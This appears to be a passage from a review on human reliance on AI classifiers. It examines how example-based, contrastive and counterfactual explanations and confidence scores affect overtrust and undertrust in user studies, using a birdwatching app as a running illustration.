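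Correct and wrong recommendations also came in the same order for all eight displays, so a participant who noticed the pattern could have predicted later errors. Yang and colleagues chose the number of leaves partly to make the order hard to memorise, and they varied the order of the displays between participants. The repeated order is therefore unlikely to have favoured the displays with examples, but it could have made all participants more accurate than they would be in ordinary use.

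The linear classifier may also have made errors easier to spot, because participants who saw photographs could use details that the classifier's measured features left out. Yang and colleagues give this as one reason photographs did better than rose charts. When the classifier confused two leaves with similar measurements, a person might still see an obvious difference. A neural network that classifies photographs works from the same pixels that the user sees, so birds that the network misclassifies may also be hard for the user to tell apart. This may partly explain why people in the bird study still followed half of the wrong names.

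### Contrasts that make people follow more

The overtrust hypothesis implies that seeing a contrast should make people harder to persuade. The diabetes experiment that Cau and colleagues cite found the opposite. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, asked 45 people without diabetes to imagine having type 1 diabetes and needing to choose an insulin dose before a meal. A fictitious system, whose rules the researchers had written, advised them to take more or less than usual.

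One group saw only the advice. Another also saw a rule that stated where the advice would change. The third saw two past situations, both as similar as possible to the present one. The same advice had proved correct in the first, and the opposite advice in the second. In the paper's example, it is 8 degrees today and the system advises a lower dose. A lower dose was also correct yesterday, at 7 degrees, but a normal dose was correct two months ago, at 31 degrees.

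Participants first practised on 18 cases and learned after each one whether they had chosen correctly. The system was wrong in six of them because some of its thresholds were incorrect. For example, the correct rule called for a higher dose above 26 degrees, but the system's rule applied only above 31. Participants then decided 30 more cases.

People who saw the contrasting examples followed the advice significantly more often than people who saw only the advice (*p* < 0.001). They also had the highest accuracy, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups (*p* = 0.19).

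Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations persuade people to follow advice even when it is wrong. They did not report results for correct and wrong advice separately, but the two totals allow a partial check of this conclusion. The system was right in two-thirds of cases, which would be 20 of 30. Suppose the examples lead someone to follow six more pieces of advice. If all six are correct, she makes six more correct decisions and her overtrust stays the same. If four are correct and two are wrong, her undertrust rate falls by 20 points and her overtrust rate rises by 20 points, but she still makes two more correct decisions.

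Overtrust must therefore have risen unless correct decisions increased as much as following did. The published results make a rise in overtrust likely, but the groups of about 15 people were too small to rule out a real gain in accuracy. We would also expect a small gain like the one observed if people had simply become more willing to follow the system, since it was right more often than wrong.

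The results may differ from the bird study's partly because of how well the rival matched the input. In the temperature example, 8 degrees is close to 7 and far from 31, so the comparison supports the advice. The same happens when the birdwatcher sees her adult Cooper's hawk beside a very different sharp-shinned hawk. Rivals should create doubt only when they match the input about as well as the predicted class does, and a poor match makes the prediction look better than it would alone. The experiment didn't vary how close the contrasting example was, so this explanation remains untested.

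Another reason may be that the studies used different comparison groups. In the diabetes experiment, people who saw contrasts also saw an example in favour of the advice, and the control group saw neither. The supporting example may have persuaded people more than the contrast discouraged them. In the bird study, both groups saw supporting examples, but the group that also saw rivals saw fewer supporting ones.

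*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change for the prediction to change. Some participants saw a point counterfactual, which gives one set of changed values, and others saw an interval counterfactual, which gives ranges. Only the intervals significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation, and the increase disappeared when the researchers hid key features of the case from participants. People who can't see all the facts may have trouble checking whether a suggested change makes sense. As with the diabetes advice, greater reliance does not by itself mean that people made fewer errors.

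### Counterfactuals in a clinical task

Min Hun Lee and Chong Jun Chew (2023) looked at wrong outputs separately in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*. Seven therapists and ten laypeople assessed the quality of stroke survivors' movements with help from an AI system. Each participant used two kinds of explanation. Feature importance showed how much each measurement, such as a joint angle, contributed to the AI's assessment. The counterfactual explanation showed how an abnormal movement would have to change to count as normal.

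Participants relied on wrong outputs 21% less with counterfactuals than with feature importance. Lee does not specify whether this is a relative reduction or a difference in percentage points. If people followed half of the wrong outputs with feature importance, the overtrust rate with counterfactuals would be about 40% if the reduction is relative and 29% if it is in percentage points.

Lee and Chew expected this result because they thought people often accept AI outputs without analysing them. Working out how a movement would have to change might make people think about the movement itself. With both kinds of explanation, the therapists relied less on wrong outputs than the laypeople did, and their assessments suffered less.

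But with either explanation, people did worse than on their own when the AI was wrong, and better when it was right. Counterfactuals therefore reduced overtrust compared with the other explanation, but wrong advice still did harm. Lee doesn't separately report how often people rejected correct outputs, so we can't tell whether undertrust rose as it did with the birds.

The study had only 17 participants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. A counterfactual also gives different information from a retrieved example. It shows a therapist what would have to change in this patient's movement, whereas a birdwatcher who sees a picture of another bird has to find the relevant difference herself.

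The direction of these effects seems to depend on what researchers compared contrasts with. People relied on wrong outputs less with contrasts than with one-class examples or feature importance, both of which can make an answer look well supported. Compared with no explanation, contrasts had mixed results. People followed fewer wrong names for leaves but more of the advice about insulin. The evidence for adding examples from rival classes is stronger for designers who already show examples from the predicted class than for those who show only its name.

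### Surprise, clutter and lost confidence

Comparative examples can have drawbacks even when they help a user catch errors. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook suggested that these examples may have surprised QuickDraw users by exposing the algorithm's limits. Such surprise can be useful, as when a birdwatcher learns something important about a prediction by discovering that another hawk looks almost the same. It does harm when the surprising picture has little to do with the prediction.

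A rule that always shows five classes will often include pictures of classes that the classifier considers very unlikely. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a pine warbler photograph, for which their first classifier gave 49% to yellow-throated vireo and 48% to pine warbler. The other three species in the top five each rounded to 0%. The first two pictures show a user almost all of the classifier's uncertainty, while the other three wrongly suggest that more species were plausible. One of the study's sample screens shows four rival species alongside "Indigo Bunting", although the classifier's confidence in that label was 100%.

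The same researchers left out improbable classes to make their second network run faster. It compared the photograph only with species that the first classifier had given a probability of at least 1%. This reduced the number of species from ten to about 2.5 per photograph, and the system's accuracy fell by only 0.08 points. An app could use the same cut-off to decide which rivals to show. People would then see several rivals for a difficult bird and none for an easy one, which might reduce undertrust. Nobody in the bird study used such a display, and it would not prevent overtrust when the classifier is confidently wrong.

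Each added picture also takes effort to compare. In the bird study, the second network worked best with ten classes, but the researchers showed people only five to keep the display readable. In the leaf study, people found the grid easiest to understand and the graph hardest. One participant complained of having to "jump all over the map" to compare leaves. In the diabetes experiment, only people who saw examples complained that the information was not concise or well arranged.

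Clutter did not always lead to worse decisions. With photographs of leaves, participants made about the same number of errors in all three layouts, even though they found the graph less helpful. With rose charts, they found the grid easier to understand but made better decisions with the tree, so a designer who relied on their preferences would have chosen the less effective layout. Yang and colleagues suggest that the tree's links made up for charts that were hard to read.

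Lee and Chew's participants also preferred feature importance, which led to more overtrust, to counterfactuals. Therapists and laypeople both rated counterfactuals as less useful, less trustworthy, more effortful and more frustrating, and were less keen to use them. This is a practical problem because people may ignore or switch off an explanation they dislike.

In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025), lay people rated six kinds of explanation for decisions such as a refused loan. Some explanations compared the applicant with another person who had received the opposite decision, while others used the applicant's own past or a hypothetical change as the comparison. People did not generally prefer these contrastive explanations or understand them best. Preferences depended on the person, the decision and the mental effort involved. Because people rated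 written scenarios, the study doesn't show whether they would have followed the decisions.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that showing several probable classes could reduce users' confidence enough to harm their decisions, especially when the stakes are high and time is short. They found a similar harm in their own study, where people who saw rival classes rejected twice as many correct names as people who didn't. In an emergency, a doctor who hesitates over a correct diagnosis might also lose time.

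Comparative examples need not reduce people's confidence in their own decisions. In the leaf study, participants rated their comfort with each decision higher with examples than without (*d* = 0.84, 95% interval 0.54 to 1.11). Seeing that the predicted species matches better than its rivals may make users surer about accepting the prediction, just as seeing a better match in a rival may make them surer about rejecting it. Confidence is most likely to fall when the predicted species and a rival seem to match equally well.

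One way to limit these drawbacks is to show evidence against a prediction only when the user is likely to need it. *Adjust for Trust* tested counter-explanations, which give reasons against the AI's answer. It compared showing them every time with showing them only when users' reported trust was above 8 out of 10. The selective version reduced over-reliance and improved decisions in almost all settings tested, especially when trust was high. It also reduced the total of over-reliance and under-reliance, so any rise in under-reliance was smaller than the fall in over-reliance.

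The birdwatcher's app could use the same principle, with pictures of rival species instead of written reasons. A user who doubts the name "Cooper's hawk" would see only the most similar pictures of Cooper's hawks, while a user who trusts the app completely would also see a sharp-shinned hawk. The app would have to ask users how much they trust it or infer this from their behavior, and reported trust predicts reliance imperfectly. Trusting users would see rival species even when the prediction is correct, so the app would need to choose pictures that leave the correct species looking like the better match in most cases.

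## How users reason from examples

Counting how often people follow or reject predictions shows whether a display changed their decisions, but not how they reached them. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud as they decided. Most had graduate degrees and experience with machine learning.

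Half of the participants read a profile from US census data, with details such as age, occupation and weekly hours, and judged whether the person earned more than $50,000. The other half read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from a list of five. After five practice cases with feedback, each participant judged 16 cases alone. They then judged the same 16 in a new order, this time with a model's prediction and an explanation:

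- For eight cases, they saw how much each feature had counted toward the prediction, as a bar chart for incomes and as coloured words for biographies.
- For the other eight, they saw the two most similar cases from the training data, each with the model's prediction and the true answer.

The models were random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, rather than neural networks. They measured similarity using the features in the profile or the words in the biography. The study is therefore better evidence of how people use examples than of how useful a neural network's nearest neighbours would be.

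The researchers chose the cases so that ten of the 16 predictions were correct. The table gives the share of right answers, calculated from the published counts.

| | Alone | With feature weights | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes, prediction correct | 73% | 86% | 91% |
| Incomes, prediction wrong | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| Incomes, all cases | 61% | 61% | 71% |
| Biographies, prediction correct | 68% | 89% | 85% |
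| Biographies, prediction wrong | 47% | 23% | 49% |
| Biographies, all cases | 60% | 64% | 71% |

The income task had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered wrongly when the prediction was wrong had followed the prediction. The overtrust rate was 82% with feature weights and 62% with examples, and the undertrust rates were 14% and 9%, respectively. Discrimination (*d′*) was 0.17 with feature weights and 1.03 with examples, while willingness to follow the model changed little. With biographies, examples also helped people avoid the model's errors, but people rejected slightly more correct predictions (15% compared with 11%).

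These rates are imprecise, because each percentage for wrong predictions shown with an explanation is based on only 39 decisions, and Chen and colleagues call their figures exploratory. Every prediction came with an explanation, so the study can't show whether examples reduced overtrust or feature weights increased it. When the model was wrong, people did about as well with examples as they had on their own, and much worse with feature weights.

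With examples, participants also did better than the model, which was right in 62.5% of the cases they saw. But the model's accuracy was that low only because the researchers deliberately included many of its errors. On ordinary test data, the income model was right 80.8% of the time and the biography model 75.4%. If participants' error rates stayed the same on that data, they would be right about 80.7% and 75.8% of the time, which is no real improvement on accepting every prediction.

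### Three routes to overriding a prediction

From the recordings, Chen and colleagues identified three kinds of intuition that led people to override a prediction:

- *Intuition about the outcome.* The person already has a strong view of the answer. One participant believed that truck drivers who haul private goods earn well, and ignored a prediction that contradicted this.
- *Intuition about features.* The person knows which details matter and finds evidence against the prediction in them. One participant noticed that the model had picked up on the word "university" but missed "adjunct", and concluded that the person was not primarily a professor.
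- *Intuition about the model's limits.* The person sees a sign that the model is unreliable on this kind of case, such as errors on both of the similar examples.

An expert birdwatcher can check a classifier's answer in three ways. She may recognise the hawk at once, notice that its tail is the wrong shape for the named species, or see signs that the classifier is unreliable. A beginner has only those signs to rely on, unless the pictures teach her what to look for in the bird.

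Feature weights seemed to interfere with people's own judgement of the answer. One participant said that the coloured words made them "think less", and people more often said they had no strong view of the answer. When people had answered correctly on their own and the model was wrong, they gave up their correct answer in 18 of 31 cases with feature weights and 14 of 38 with examples. In four of the 18 cases, they disagreed with the explanation but still followed the prediction.

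Examples appeared beside the case, so participants could read the case before looking at the examples. Some participants also learned new features from the examples. One changed their answer from "psychologist" to "teacher" after learning from an example that an organisation in the biography was related to teaching. This may help explain why examples sometimes helped people correct a mistake they shared with the model. When both the participant and the model had been wrong, participants found the right answer in 10 of 40 cases with examples, compared with 3 of 47 with feature weights.

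The same intuitions can lead people to reject correct predictions. With feature weights, participants rejected 6 of the 95 correct predictions that matched their own earlier answer, mostly because they disputed some detail of the explanation. With examples, they rejected none of 88. But examples may also have made it easier to keep a wrong answer. When participants' earlier answer was wrong and the prediction was correct, they switched to the prediction in 62% of cases with examples, compared with 71% with feature weights.

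### What the labels on the examples reveal

Participants saw the model's prediction and the true answer for each example, so they could tell whether the model had been right about similar cases. The next table combines the two tasks.

| Model's predictions for the two examples | Wrong predictions: participants gave the right answer | Correct predictions: participants rejected them |
|---|---|---|
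| Both right | 9 of 33 | 6 of 93 |
| One right, one wrong | 5 of 22 | 10 of 37 |
| Both wrong | 20 of 23 | no such cases |

Two errors on similar cases were a strong warning, and people heeded it. The warning was also reliable, since it appeared beside 23 of the 78 wrong predictions and none of the 130 correct ones.

When the model had been wrong about one of the two examples, people caught no more wrong predictions than when it had been right about both, and they rejected more correct ones. A single error also gave almost no information about whether the prediction was correct, because 37% of the predictions shown with one were wrong, about the same as in the whole set. These comparisons are rough because there were so few cases, but they suggest that a weak warning can cause undertrust without reducing overtrust.

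People may have heeded the model's errors on both examples because they showed that the model was unreliable, or because the examples' true answers indicated the right answer for the case. If the model predicts a low income for the case and both examples, but both examples have high incomes, the true answers point to "high". One participant reported trusting the true answers of similar cases more than the model's predictions. But people did more than copy the true answer of the nearest example, which would have made them right only 63% of the time for incomes and 60% for biographies. They were right 71% of the time in both tasks.

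Suppose the bird app mistakes a young sharp-shinned hawk for a Cooper's hawk. It could show the birdwatcher a similar stored photograph, labeled with both the app's answer (Cooper's hawk) and the correct species (sharp-shinned hawk). She would then learn that the app has made the same mistake before, even if she can't tell the species apart herself. The app can show this photograph if it chooses from all the birds that the classifier labeled Cooper's hawks, but not if it chooses only from true Cooper's hawks.

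Neural networks often classify nearly all of their training photographs correctly, even when they make many mistakes on new ones. If the app showed neighbours from the training set, the network would therefore look reliable even on the kinds of photographs it often gets wrong. To reveal where the network makes mistakes, the app would have to show labelled photographs that the developers had kept out of training.

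Even then, most errors would come without a warning. In the think-aloud study, a double error accompanied 29% of wrong predictions. At that rate, a bird classifier that is right 90% of the time would make ten errors in every 100 predictions, and about seven of them would carry no warning. After seeing many rows of correctly classified examples, the birdwatcher might take a row without errors as proof that the name is right.

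### Why Wang and Yin found less benefit

A much larger experiment gave a less favourable result. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) had 782 people predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 people predict whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. For each of 32 predictions, participants gave their own answer, saw the model's prediction, and then gave a final answer. Some saw no explanation, while others saw nearest neighbours, counterfactuals, or one of two feature-based explanations. According to Chen and colleagues, examples did less than feature-based explanations to help people rely on the model appropriately.

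Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict:

| | Chen and colleagues | Wang and Yin |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 26, mostly experienced with machine learning | 1,343 across two tasks |
| Tasks | Incomes and professions | Reoffending and forest cover |
| Procedure | Thinking aloud, with their own answers given in an earlier phase | Own answer just before each prediction |
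| Examples shown | The two nearest cases, whatever the model had predicted | One case with the same prediction and one with a different prediction |
| Model errors among the examples | Shown | Never shown |

Chen and colleagues emphasize the choice of examples most. Wang and Yin showed participants only examples that the model had classified correctly, so participants never saw it fail on a similar case. They also always showed one example for the prediction and one against it, so the pattern of labels was the same whether the prediction was right or wrong. Participants could learn something only by judging which example was more similar to the case, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the examples were not always very similar to it.

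The birdwatcher faces the same comparison when she sees one Cooper's hawk and one sharp-shinned hawk. People can compare photographs at a glance, but comparing two defendants requires weighing a difference in age against a difference in criminal record. This may be one reason contrasts reduced overtrust in the bird study but examples did less well here.

Participants' knowledge probably also mattered. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about reoffending than about forest cover, and Wang and Yin found that the effects of explanations differed greatly between the two tasks. Someone who knows nothing about forests has no basis for deciding whether elevation or soil makes two areas similar.

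Neither study shows which explanation is better in general. Wang and Yin's result is much less likely to be due to chance, but the examples in their study hid the model's errors. The think-aloud study used more informative examples, but its participants were a few highly educated people whom the researchers had asked to explain their reasoning.

Prototypes can also prompt people to reject wrong predictions. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and co-authors (not the team behind MMD-critic) in which people followed fewer wrong predictions when shown prototypes of each class than when shown feature-based explanations. Prototypes don't show the model's past errors, so Chen and colleagues think people noticed when a prototype did not resemble the input. Kim and co-authors also asked participants to rate that resemblance, which makes a mismatch hard to overlook. Users of an ordinary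 app might not compare the two so carefully.

### The effort of checking

Users have to decide whether the pictures are worth studying at all. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe this decision as a weighing of costs and benefits. In a simplified version, checking an explanation is worthwhile when

(*q* − *p*)*V* > *k*,

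where *p* is the chance of a right decision if the user accepts the prediction unchecked, *q* is the chance if she checks, *V* is what a right decision is worth to her and *k* is the cost of checking. If the classifier is right 90% of the time and checking would raise her chance to 93%, checking gains only 3% of *V*. For a hobbyist this may not repay even ten seconds of comparing tails. For someone about to eat a mushroom, it will.

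Experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues are consistent with this account. When a task was hard, explanations reduced overreliance compared with showing only the prediction. Overreliance increased when explanations were harder to understand and decreased when people could earn a bonus for good performance. People also gave up money to work with an AI whose explanations were easier to understand. The researchers conclude that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice.

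By this account, comparative examples should work best when the important difference is easy to see. Five crowded photographs of similar hawks raise *k*, while two birds in the same pose lower it. But explanations that are easy to understand can also mislead. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested four kinds of explanation, none based on retrieved examples, on 200 people. People understood feature importance and pictures of the model's decision surface best, but they were also most likely to read into them information that they did not contain. Those who did so tended to be overconfident. People may misread photographs in the same way, for instance by assuming that the classifier relied on the same resemblance they noticed.

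A designer can require checking instead of making it easier. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", interfaces that make people think before they accept advice. One of the three designs asked people to make their own decision before seeing the advice. The forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations beside the recommendations. But people liked them less, and those who enjoy thinking hard, as measured by the Need for Cognition scale, benefited more.

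Thinking harder is not enough for users to catch an error if the explanation contains nothing that could reveal it. Participants in the think-aloud study talked through each decision, but they still followed 82% of wrong income predictions when they saw feature weights.

### When people change their minds

How much attention people pay to an explanation also depends on whether they already agree with the prediction. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI suggestion that was right in about 73% of cases, and gave a final answer. Some saw no explanation, while others saw the importance of each feature shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text. The analysis covers 283 people and was exploratory, because the researchers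 had planned to study something else.

The researchers changed their plans after discovering how little time participants spent on the explanations. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the final answer. The researchers had also hidden an instruction in one explanation to test whether people were reading, and 87% of those tested missed it. That test probably exaggerates how often people skip explanations, because it came on the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. But in general, people spent only about half as long on the final answer when the AI agreed with them.

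This is a problem for any display meant to reduce overtrust. If the birdwatcher believes she saw a Cooper's hawk and the app wrongly agrees, she has little reason to look at the picture of the sharp-shinned hawk beside it. She will study the pictures mainly when the app contradicts her.

When the AI disagreed with their first answer, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they still rejected about half of the suggestions that would have corrected their mistakes. Text and bar charts made people more likely to switch. Among people without experience of AI, text led 77% to switch when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so it persuaded them almost regardless of whether the AI was right.

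People who spent longer on their first answer were less likely to change it. Spillner and colleagues therefore ask whether making users commit to an answer might increase undertrust as well as reducing overtrust. Accuracy rose from 65.5% before the suggestion to 72.3% after it, slightly below what it would have been if people had accepted every suggestion.

These explanations were all feature-based, and some of the suggestions came from a simulated AI. Photographs might get more attention than text because people take them in quickly. An experimenter could test this by recording where people look and comparing cases where the prediction matches their first answer with cases where it does not.

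### Knowledge of the classes

In Ford and Keane's comparison of Arabic and Kannada numerals, participants spent as long on wrong classifications of the unfamiliar Kannada numerals as on wrong classifications of Arabic ones, but recognised far fewer of the errors. They seem to have missed the Kannada errors because they lacked knowledge, rather than because they didn't try hard enough. If so, giving them more time may not help.

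The three routes help explain this result, because they gave participants almost no basis for challenging a wrong answer. People who can't read Kannada have no useful intuition about the outcome or the features. The remaining route is through signs of the network's limits, but Ford and Keane do not say that participants could see whether the network had classified the neighbours correctly.

They also seemed unaware of the problem. Their ratings of trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two sets of numerals. With both sets, they rated the examples as more helpful when the classification was correct. Ford and Keane suggest that people may call an explanation helpful simply because the answer was easy to judge. A beginner's praise for an app's pictures is therefore poor evidence that the pictures help her catch mistakes.

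The experiment tested the same people on familiar and unfamiliar material, so it shows the effect of knowing a class separate from other differences between experts and beginners. It did not test whether labels on the neighbours would have helped with Kannada.

Chen and colleagues expect people with little knowledge to benefit most from examples that reveal the model's errors, because using them takes no expertise. In support, they report that the five participants who scored lowest when working alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples. This is weak evidence. People chosen for their low scores tend to do better the next time anyway, partly because bad luck contributed to their low scores, and the 52.5% figure comes from only 40 decisions.

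Another approach is to teach users the domain knowledge they lack. Ford and Keane describe an experiment by Dikmen and Burns in which non-experts made investments with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Participants who were also told why each factor mattered made fewer risky investments, sometimes against the assistant's advice, and trusted the assistant less. In the hawk example, a note beside the photographs could explain that the shape of the tail separates the species better than the colour of the breast. The birdwatcher could then check the tail in the pictures instead of judging overall resemblance.

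### Contrasts aimed at the user's likely mistake

The comparative displays in the bird study used the classifier's most probable classes as alternatives, but the user may have a different one in mind. If the network's second choice is sharp-shinned hawk but the birdwatcher thinks she saw a goshawk, a picture of a sharp-shinned hawk doesn't answer her question.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built contrasts around the answer that people were likely to give. Their participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. The system worked in four steps:

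1. A simulated AI chose an exercise.
2. A second model, trained on other people's answers, predicted which wrong exercise people would probably choose.
3. The system compared the two exercises on intensity, goals and preferences, and kept only the points on which they differed.
4. A language model turned these points into a short written explanation.

One fictional person, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system suggested pilates because it does more for flexibility, but its explanation also mentioned that many people would choose resistance training for her. A one-sided explanation would list all the advantages of pilates without mentioning resistance training.

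The experiment compared five groups totaling 628 people. Each person first chose exercises for five characters without help. They then chose for 14 more, with AI support in all but one group, and finally for another five without help, to measure learning. The AI was right in 71.4% of the supported cases.

| | Right answers afterwards, without help | Wrong suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
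| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 43% | 59% |

People learned significantly more from explanations that drew a contrast with the predicted mistake than from one-sided explanations. But they followed wrong suggestions just as often, and their accuracy while using the AI was about the same (56% and 58%). An explanation can teach people about a task without making them better at rejecting the AI's errors while they do it.

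However, the way the researchers produced the AI's errors made the experiment a poor test of whether contrasts curb overtrust. When the AI was wrong, it suggested the exercise people were most likely to choose by mistake, and the explanation contrasted this with a less tempting wrong exercise, so the right answer never appeared in the contrast. This is like telling the birdwatcher that her sharp-shinned hawk is a Cooper's hawk and then explaining why it isn't a goshawk. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people chose the better of two bad options, and that future work should test contrasts in which the alternative is better than the AI's choice.

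The explanations also gave only reasons why the AI's choice was better. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study of fact-checking in which a language model gave evidence both for and against a claim, and people relied less on its wrong answers. A photograph of a rival species is closer to this two-sided evidence, because the user can decide that the rival matches better.

Learning could still reduce both errors later. A birdwatcher who has learned how the two hawks differ can judge the next photograph herself and is less likely to reject a correct name or accept a wrong one. The experiment measured learning only immediately afterwards, so it can't show how long this benefit would last.

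Comparing the AI's choice with the user's own answer can also lead her to abandon a correct answer. The group that answered first and then saw this comparison followed 59% of the AI's wrong suggestions, no fewer than the group given one-sided explanations. Earlier research had found that committing to an answer first reduces overreliance, but Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an argument against the user's own choice was persuasive enough to cancel this effect. For example, if the birdwatcher correctly types "sharp-shinned hawk" and the app misidentifies the bird as a Cooper's hawk, it would give her reasons to think that her answer is wrong.

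## Confidence scores and disclosed limitations

A birdwatcher who compares photographs of hawks has to work out for herself whether the app is likely to be wrong. The developers could instead tell her directly, by showing a confidence score beside each name, describing the kinds of photograph on which the app often fails, or training her on selected cases before she starts to rely on it.

### Calibrated and overconfident scores

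A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among its predictions with 80% confidence, for example, about 80% should be correct. Calibration in this sense is a property of the classifier, whereas Lee and See's calibrated trust is a property of the user.

Suppose the bird app names 100 hawks and shows one of three confidence levels with each name.

| Confidence shown | Names | Correct names | Share correct |
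|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 | 85% |
| 80% | 25 | 16 | 64% |
| 60% | 15 | 8 | 53% |

This app is overconfident at every level. Its average confidence is 86%, but only 75% of its names are correct. The *expected calibration error*, a common measure of miscalibration, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions at each level. The gaps here are 10, 16 and 7 points, which gives an expected calibration error of 11 points.

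If the birdwatcher follows every name with at least 80% confidence, she follows 85 names. Going by the scores, she should expect 8 of them to be wrong, but 18 are. Her overtrust rate is 72% and her undertrust rate is 11%.

Developers can often reduce overconfidence after training. One simple method, temperature scaling, raises each class's score to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the scores to add up to 1. With *T* = 2, the scores for the hawk on the fence change from 0.62, 0.35 and 0.03 to 0.51, 0.38 and 0.11. Cooper's hawk still has the highest score, so the classifier is as accurate as before. Developers choose *T* using labelled photographs kept out of training. These photographs should resemble the ones users will take, because an app that is well calibrated on sharp pictures may be overconfident on blurry ones.

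Suppose the app now shows confidence scores of 85%, 64% and 53%, and the birdwatcher still follows only names with at least 80% confidence. Her overtrust rate falls to 36%, but her undertrust rate rises to 32%. She correctly accepts or rejects 67 names instead of 74, because she rejects names with 64% confidence even though they are right more often than wrong.

A score can also be perfectly calibrated and still useless for judging a single prediction. If the app is right 75% of the time and shows 75% beside every name, the birdwatcher learns how often it is right overall, but not which names to doubt.

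### Why better-calibrated trust may not improve decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested confidence scores on 72 people. Participants judged incomes from census profiles, as in the think-aloud study by Chen and colleagues. The researchers checked that their models' scores were well calibrated, noting that classifiers' scores are not always.

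After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more. They gave their own answer, saw information from the model, chose a final answer and then received feedback. They earned five cents for each right answer and lost two for each wrong one. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%, so participants saw more low-confidence predictions than they would in ordinary use. The model was right in 75% of these cases, compared with 84% on ordinary test data.

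Without scores, people switched to the model's answer about equally often at every confidence level. With scores, they switched more often when the model's confidence was above 80%, but the scores made little difference between 50% and 80%. The scores therefore improved trust calibration, because people relied on the model more when it was more likely to be right. The same pattern appeared among participants who had to hand a case over to the model without seeing its prediction.

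But their final answers were no more accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and less accurate than the model at every confidence level, so they had no better answer when the model's confidence was low. When its confidence was high, they usually agreed with it already, so greater trust changed few decisions.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the bird app chooses between two species and is right on 95% of easy photographs and 55% of hard ones. The birdwatcher is right on 85% and 50%, and her mistakes are independent of the app's. Without confidence scores, she takes the app's answer in half of their disagreements. With scores, she takes it in 80% of disagreements about easy photographs and 30% of those about hard ones. The table shows how accurate her final answers are, and how accurate they would be if she were right on 80% of the hard photographs.

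| | Easy | Hard | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner, no scores | 90.0% | 52.5% | 71.3% |
| Beginner, with scores | 93.0% | 51.5% | 72.3% |
| Better at hard photographs, no scores | 90.0% | 67.5% | 78.8% |
| Better at hard photographs, with scores | 93.0% | 72.5% | 82.8% |

The beginner gains one point from the scores, and the more skilled birdwatcher gains four. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that calibrated trust will help more when people know things that the model doesn't. They tried to give some participants this advantage by telling them that the model ignored marital status. These participants trusted the model about as much as the others did, which was reasonable because the omission lowered its accuracy by only one point.

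In a second experiment, nine people saw a bar chart of feature weights instead of a confidence score. The researchers thought a doubtful prediction might have no strong reasons behind it and that people would notice. People switched about equally often at every confidence level, as they had without any explanation, and their accuracy did not improve. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

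Neither experiment included example photographs or similar cases, so neither can show whether a score works better than examples. Unlike a picture of a rival species, a low score doesn't suggest another answer.

### Explaining the uncertainty

A user may also want to know why a classifier is confident. Le, Miller and colleagues (*Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, 2023) looked for small changes to an input that would alter the model's confidence but not its predicted class. Like Min-Edit, which edits images until the prediction changes, their method balances the size of the change against closeness to a target, but the target is a confidence level the user chooses.

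In one example, the model predicted with 57.8% confidence that a 63-year-old service worker earned less than $50,000. If the same person had been a manager, the model would have made the same prediction, but with 30.1% confidence.

Le and colleagues defined confidence as the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely classes, so these percentages are not the chances of being correct. With only two classes, a confidence of 57.8% means the model gave its answer a probability of 78.9%. A user who read the 57.8% as the chance of a correct prediction would trust the model too little, even if its probabilities were perfectly calibrated.

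The researchers tested the explanations on 180 people, half of whom saw predictions about income and half about employees leaving a company. Participants picked which of three cases the model would be most confident about. One group saw tables of altered cases, another saw graphs of how confidence changed with a feature, and the third saw no explanation. Both kinds of explanation improved people's answers and raised their reported trust.

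The group without explanations saw nothing about the model's confidence, so it had little information for judging how much to trust the model. Participants also never decided whether to follow a prediction, so it is unclear whether the higher trust would have led to more or fewer errors.

People's written comments are more useful here because they show how people reason from examples. In one question, the lower an employee's daily pay, the more confident the model was that they would leave. The table of examples included daily pay of 400, and the three employees in the question earned 200, 201 and 247. One participant chose 247 because it was closest to 400, although the trend pointed to 200. People who saw tables often looked for the most similar case and missed the trend, which was easier to see in a graph.

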